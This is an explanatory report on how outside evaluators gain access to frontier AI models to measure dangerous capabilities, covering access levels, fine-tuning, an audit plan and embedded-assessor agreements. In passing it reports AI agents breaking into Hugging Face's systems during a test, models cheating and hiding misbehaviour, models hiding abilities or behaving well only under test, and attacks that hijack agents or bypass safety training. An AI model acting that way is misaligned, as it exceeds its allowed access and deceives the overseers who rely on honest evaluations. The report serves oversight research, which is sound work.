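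White-box access allows more direct methods. A model's gradients show how small changes would affect its output, so software can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt look promising. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues also count as a white-box method, can restore abilities that safety training has suppressed.

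Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. If a classifier reading the model's internal activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't doing this. They concede that such methods are imperfect. An equivalent test for a complicated skill, such as breaking into a network, is harder to imagine.

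Outside-the-box access helps auditors fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning needs carefully configured code and settings, which developers often choose after weeks or months of testing. An auditor who has to work these out herself may train the model badly and mistake the poor result for a lack of ability.

Casper and colleagues review other people's research and report no experiments of their own, and much of their argument concerns bias, explanations and harmful behaviour. Later experiments on planted and unlearned abilities mostly support what they say about fine-tuning, although a good prompt sometimes worked better than fine-tuning. Their category of black-box access also includes auditors who can only query a helpful-only model, even though these auditors avoid the refusals and classifiers that distort customer-style tests.

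In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. They say black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice, work the same way on any model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. They do not settle when an auditor needs more access.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that many capability evaluations needed only the ability to query a model, preferably after fine-tuning. Some of the researchers they interviewed expected deeper access to matter more as models improved.

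### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that auditors and developers could negotiate over. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The second and third levels include the model access and information from the level before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; helpful-only version; copies from earlier in training; raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to classifiers |
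| Information | System prompt and available tools; topics in the training data; basic statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Sampling settings and tool configurations; detailed methods of internal tests | Design of the developer's scaffold; full internal reports and transcripts; contents of the training data |
| Working days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

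The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice. AL1 is already much better than customer API access, because it includes a helpful-only model and a way to switch off the classifiers.

AL2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can fine-tune the model on her own data. She can upload training examples, have the developer's servers run the training, and query the result without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues call this "unfiltered" fine-tuning. A service that filtered out dangerous training examples would be little use for testing dangerous abilities.

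Only AL3 includes fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which lets auditors decide what the training rewards and penalises. Bucknall and Trager put other changes to the training process, such as keeping part of the model fixed, in the same category.

Papers differ on which level of access includes fine-tuning. For Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning requires at least "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues mention fine-tuning in their general definition of white-box access, but their table puts training on custom data in the grey-box category. An auditor negotiating with a developer should therefore name the training method she needs.

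Bucknall and Trager list reinforcement learning separately, but Charnock and colleagues don't say which level it belongs to. An auditor with AL2 can still do a simple version of it by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, much as Greenblatt and colleagues did. For the password tasks, she would need only her marking script and permission to upload data.

The levels don't specify how many queries an auditor can make, how many tokens each run may use or how much computing power she gets for training. An auditor with AL3 access but a low rate limit could still report a false negative.

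At AL1, the auditor learns which tools the product has, but she doesn't learn how the developer's scaffold works until AL3. Claude Opus 4.7's score on GAIA varied by as much as 28 points between set-ups, so this information could matter at any level. Without it, she has to build and debug her own scaffold. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to build scaffolds, design new tests or rerun failed ones. They also say that extra information is worth less in a short evaluation, because the auditor doesn't have time to use it.

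### Whether more access is always better

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much auditors gain from deeper access, and whether other resources can replace it. (Cen also co-wrote the defence of black-box access.) They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which receives information from the audited model and has to answer a question about it. They varied three resources:

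- Access runs from the model's final output, through its output probabilities, to more and more of its internal layers.
- Data is the number of queries to the model, or the number of recorded conversations with it.
- Computing power is the size of the probe. It has nothing to do with how many tokens the audited model may use.

They trained and tested the probe 64 times for each combination of resources, then drew contour lines connecting the combinations that gave equally good results. If a line connects deep access and little data to shallow access and a lot of data, the auditor can use more data to make up for shallower access.

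| Audit question | Models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer to a query, or its answer to a different one? | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

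On the question about groups, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. On the question about false reporting, a probe with access only to the model's predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it used.

The lie-detection results show that access to more internal layers brings diminishing returns, and that extra data cannot always replace that access. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, which is 0.5 for guessing. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised this by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, so 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing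 layer. For Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

Probes with all the data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. Deeper access lowered the score on some of these other kinds, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. The contour lines also partly reflect luck, because they use the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test itself.

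The study applies to capability evaluations only by analogy, because none of its three tasks measures a dangerous capability or involves fine-tuning the audited model. A success rate, like the difference between groups, is an average of a model's results, so an evaluator estimating one should probably spend money on queries first. Finding an ability that a model hides is more like detecting false reports, where the outputs alone may not be enough.

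Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access by running more queries. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right one-letter answer to a question. An auditor who can see token probabilities learns this from one query, while one who can't would need 2,100 queries to get the standard error down to one percentage point. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that giving a model many attempts could reveal much of the capability that reinforcement learning would have brought out. But if the customer version blocks every request, more queries can't replace access to a helpful-only model.

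Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but they also suggest that token probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation. They disagree with Goyal and colleagues less than it seems, since both groups expect substitutability to depend on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together. For capability evaluations, this would mean adding query and token allowances to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

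### Leaks, staff time and delayed releases

Developers have reasons to resist such requests. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients can reveal more. Even ordinary outputs carry some risk because, as Bucknall and Trager point out, a competitor can train its own model to imitate them. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

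Evaluations of dangerous abilities can produce dangerous material. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for hacking then has training data, working methods and a model that is better at hacking than the original. Charnock and colleagues also note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out an attack.

The developer's staff have to set up and supervise the access, and a long evaluation may delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the auditors may test a different version from the one it releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard procedures to shorten negotiations. Auditors could also repeat a few tests on the final version.

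The simplest technical safeguard is to provide access through an API and keep the weights on the developer's servers. OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. They also describe a scheme in which auditors get full access to a mock model, use it to write and debug their tests, then submit them for the developer to run on the real model. More flexible APIs are harder to secure, because some combinations of internal information could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

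API access also lets the developer see the auditor's tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. The evaluator with the password tasks would therefore want a written agreement that the developer won't train on them or read them before she reports her results.

Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work but call it "currently unfeasible" because no international authority for AI inspections exists and governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies. These objections apply mainly to compulsory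 inspections across borders, and Tlaie and Farrell think voluntary visits are already possible.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, could protect both sides without a visit. The developer would put in the model, the auditor would put in her tests, and only the agreed results would come out. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep such inputs private, but said nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still expected that privacy tools of this kind would need to become more efficient and simpler to operate before developers could rely on them at scale.

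Most of what capability evaluators need doesn't depend on enclaves. They can query a helpful-only model and fine-tune it on their own data through an API, with confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts to limit leaks. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. They base this partly on practice in other industries, which may not carry over to models that are themselves dangerous. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

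### An audit plan for the 100 password tasks

Suppose the evaluator has AL2 access and wants to know what skilled criminals could do with the model if they stole its weights. Her numbers in this example are reasonable, but she could defend others.

Before testing, she writes down what counts as a success and randomly divides the tasks into 50 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 40 for the final test. She may read the model's answers to the training and settings tasks, but not to the test tasks, because adjusting the prompt to fit the test tasks would inflate the score. She also asks the developer to keep the same version of the model available throughout. She then proceeds in six steps.

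1. **Test the customer version.** She makes five attempts at each of the 100 tasks with default settings. This gives her a baseline and a count of refusals.
2. **Remove the safeguards.** She repeats the test on a helpful-only version with the classifiers off and changes nothing else. She also gives both versions some harmless programming questions, in case the removal of refusals has weakened the model.
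3. **Improve the set-up.** Using only the 60 tasks she may read, she corrects the answer format, raises the length limit, adds a tool for running code and compares three scaffolds, including one the developer recommends.
4. **Add attempts and computing.** With the best scaffold, she makes ten attempts at each of the 40 test tasks. Each run has a limit of 50 million tokens, and she records when it first produces a correct answer. The model may submit several answers and learn whether each is correct, since a criminal could also see whether the password appears.
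5. **Fine-tune.** She trains the helpful-only model on the 50 training tasks, uses the 10 to choose settings, and makes ten attempts at each test task. She does this in three independent training runs and reports them all.
6. **Run the controls.** She gives the same training to a weaker model from the same developer, and to a password-locked copy of the original.

The auditor removes refusals early because they would waste attempts in every later step. She fine-tunes the model near the end because by then she can use its successful attempts at the training tasks as demonstrations.

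The 400 runs in step 4 give her a curve of success against tokens. By McFadyen and colleagues' standard, the curve would still count as flat with one additional success in the last doubling of tokens (a slope of 0.8), but not with two (a slope of 1.7). With so little data, she should treat a nearly flat curve as uncertain and try a higher token limit on the unsolved tasks.

Suppose the model solves 15 of the 40 test tasks at least once. For each of the other 25, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. If the auditor makes 50 more attempts at each and they all fail, that limit drops to about 5%. Across the 25 tasks, the 1,250 new failures put the average success rate below 0.24% for this set-up. This figure excludes the first ten attempts at each task because she chose these tasks for the model's failure on those attempts. Failed runs often use their whole budget, so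 at AISI's maximum of nearly $60 a run, the new attempts could cost up to $75,000.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model solves 18 of the 40 tasks at least once across the three training runs, including the original 15. The weaker model's score after the same training helps show how much of the skill came from the data. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers provide "model families", which would make this comparison easier to interpret because the models share the same training data and methods and differ mainly in size.

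She uses the password-locked copy to test her method. If her training can't recover an ability she knows is there, she can learn little about the original model from the training's failure on the remaining 22 tasks.

It would be wrong to report that the model "can't solve" those 22 tasks. Casper and colleagues stress that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results, so she could write:

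Without safeguards, the model solved 15 of 40 test tasks in up to 60 attempts each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. After fine-tuning on 50 similar tasks, it solved 18 in 30 attempts each. It never solved the other 22. The audit compared three scaffolds and did not include large-scale reinforcement learning. A group with better tools, more training data or more computing power might get the model to solve more of the tasks.

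She should attach the success curve and the results of both controls, and say when she would repeat the audit. If the developer had given her only a customer account and time for one attempt per task, her conclusion would have to be much narrower: "The released product solved 12 of 100 tasks in one attempt each and refused 20. The test does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, with tools or with more attempts."

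## What outside evaluators are given in practice

The audit plan for the password tasks depends on permission to fine-tune the model. Evaluators were already asking for this when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's view that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's risky abilities would also need experiments on the final version of the model and fine-tuning by ARC itself. Outside evaluators have since obtained final versions, versions with fewer safeguards and raw reasoning text, but there is still very little public evidence that they have fine-tuned a closed frontier model.

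### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning. The name "railfree" suggests that OpenAI had removed safeguards, but METR doesn't explain which ones, so that version may still have refused some requests because of its training. Such refusals would matter less for METR's software tasks than for a biology test, because models seldom refuse ordinary programming.

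OpenAI also gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents. Such a guide can save evaluators from building a scaffold that suits the model badly. METR's list of what OpenAI provided includes neither fine-tuning nor the length of the evaluation.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR's own time-horizon estimates were too unreliable to support this conclusion alone, so it depends partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

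METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review would check for confidential information and not the conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

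### Government testers and the effect of a short visit

In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some protections lifted, along with internal policy documents and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, included weekly meetings and produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. AISI was looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse, so these reports don't measure how much biology the models knew.

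AISI's hacking tests are closer to a capability evaluation. AISI ran one on OpenAI's models with the classifiers off, and in April 2026 it ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on the 32-step network attack. Few customers could arrange either test. AISI tested Mythos Preview without training it further, so the scores don't show what fine-tuning would add.

Extra working time can overturn a negative result, as it did in 2025 after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. After further analysis, its team combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the flaws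 as harmless. Evaluators testing a model's abilities rather than a product's security can make the same mistake if they run out of time.

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had very little time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They began with two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

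### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. These evaluators could in principle avoid many of the problems of short tests through an API, because they would have more time, could ask staff how the developer set up its own tests, and could use internal tools.

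Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This work includes evaluating the models and trying to make them misbehave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

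On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. Direct funding alone doesn't violate the last condition. A large consulting firm may find it harder than a small non-profit to meet the condition about other business.

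METR, which Anthropic added in October, works without payment but accepts access and tokens from AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR's access is the deepest that either company has announced. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without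 revealing what Anthropic removed.

It's unclear from the public terms whether METR may fine-tune Anthropic's models. If the company's risk assessment teams fine-tune models for their assessments, equivalent access should include fine-tuning. The ban on architectural details needn't prevent this, since customers of some services already fine-tune models whose architecture they don't know.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

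- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit whose tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the first and lowest tier of access, even though this is one of the fields where refusals and missing training are most likely to hide what a model can do. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

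### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

Apollo Research has the longest engagement with a published length. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether a model tries to undermine the training and controls meant to keep it, or its successors, in line with its developers' intentions. They will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo will receive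 relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and available reasoning, and the ability to query models saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments within that run. In a footnote quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. The scope of a second assessment, of the monitors themselves, had not yet been agreed.

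*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms on which Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can read raw reasoning and a large number of past transcripts, and can run some of their own tests. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for their work. They may ask for more access, and will publish what they asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected their conclusions. They can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

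Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its researchers will analyse models' internals during training, and OpenAI says the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Evaluator and company | What it can test | Reasoning text | Time | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, through an API | Raw | Not stated | Needed OpenAI's approval |
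| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, including copies from during training | Where available, from training runs | Four months | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |
| METR at OpenAI | Copies of the model from one large training run | Not specified | Not stated | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one internal-only | Raw | Six weeks | After redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
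| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can | Not specified | Not stated | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

In all five cases, the public descriptions don't specify whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model. The evaluators may have unannounced permission, or they may not have asked, since most of them are studying something else.

### Assessing behaviour instead of ability

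OpenAI states that its first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". They cover what models tend to do and whether OpenAI would catch it. None of the four is tasked with measuring how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network if a determined group drew out its full capabilities.

A favourable report from all four assessors would therefore leave the elicitation gap for dangerous abilities unmeasured. However, some of the access would help to measure it. Rewards and reasoning from a training run could help to show whether a model was holding back, and copies of the model from different stages of training could show when an ability appeared.

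The alignment assessments also involve proving a negative. One claim Apollo will assess is that strong tests do not provoke subversion. If Apollo finds none, readers will need to know how likely its tests were to detect it, just as they would when a model fails a capability test. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass, which is one reason for Apollo to also look at records of training and everyday use.

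METR said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it tested capability first because it thinks a lack of ability does more than good behaviour to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's faults, including cheating and hiding misbehaviour, were obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. If later models show far fewer faults, they may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't show which without deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's new assessments address that problem directly, so they are a sensible use of embedded evaluators, even though they don't measure the limits of what the models can do.

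### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics soon compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters, she said, because they "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For a capability evaluator, a blind spot might be a prompt format or a tool that OpenAI's staff know improves the model's results.

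Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest candidates. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold material merely because it was unfavourable.

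Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was backing away from its pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as an employee and aren't "hired to do a specific job".

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

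In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's whole scope as part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, accused Meinke of misrepresenting what was only the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

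Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge whether Apollo has enough access for its four questions. The broader complaint is easier to assess. Transluce, which negotiated its own terms and has little reason to belittle them, says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Together with OpenAI's footnote about METR, this is good evidence that the first phase falls short of what Altman promised. (Mother Jones, which made the same criticism, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

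Developers have reason to be cautious. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with internal access to several AI companies would be a more attractive target.

### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule about capability testing. It asks signatories to give evaluators appropriate access and at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and to match their elicitation to what potential misusers could do. The elicitation requirement is the most relevant to fine-tuning, since some misusers might be able to train the model. The word "appropriate" leaves more room for disagreement, because a company and an evaluator can reasonably differ about what access a particular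 test needs.

Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are both longer than the code's 20 business days, but neither team is there to run capability tests, so these periods don't show that OpenAI gives such tests enough time. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does concern capability, but it gives no duration.

In the United States, the companies' commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI present their embedded evaluators as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the relevant commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. A company could have its safety controls assessed thoroughly without letting anyone test how far fine-tuning would raise a model's score.

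Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce has chosen to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions. It also proposed that evaluators of unreleased models ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. This access would also help evaluators who have permission to fine-tune.

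None of this requires evaluators to report whether they could fine-tune the model. This is unclear from the public descriptions of all five arrangements in the table, and one line in each report would settle it.

### Fine-tuning by the developers themselves

Outside evaluators would have less need to fine-tune models if developers did the fine-tuning well and let others check the results. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is the clearest public example, but OpenAI was about to publish the weights, after which anyone could have done the same. A developer that keeps its weights private has less reason to do such training, unless it takes the risk of theft seriously or lets customers fine-tune. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 in some biology tests, but testing that version doesn't show how much training on the task would add.

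METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a way to check tests that a developer keeps private. For a 2025 review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR later reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how Anthropic's staff use the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

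A reviewer with access like this could ask whether the developer had fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task, how many examples and training runs it had used, and whether it had confirmed that the method worked by using it to recover a planted ability. She could publish the answers without releasing the training data. She would still depend on the developer to have done the training, because a review can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to bring out.
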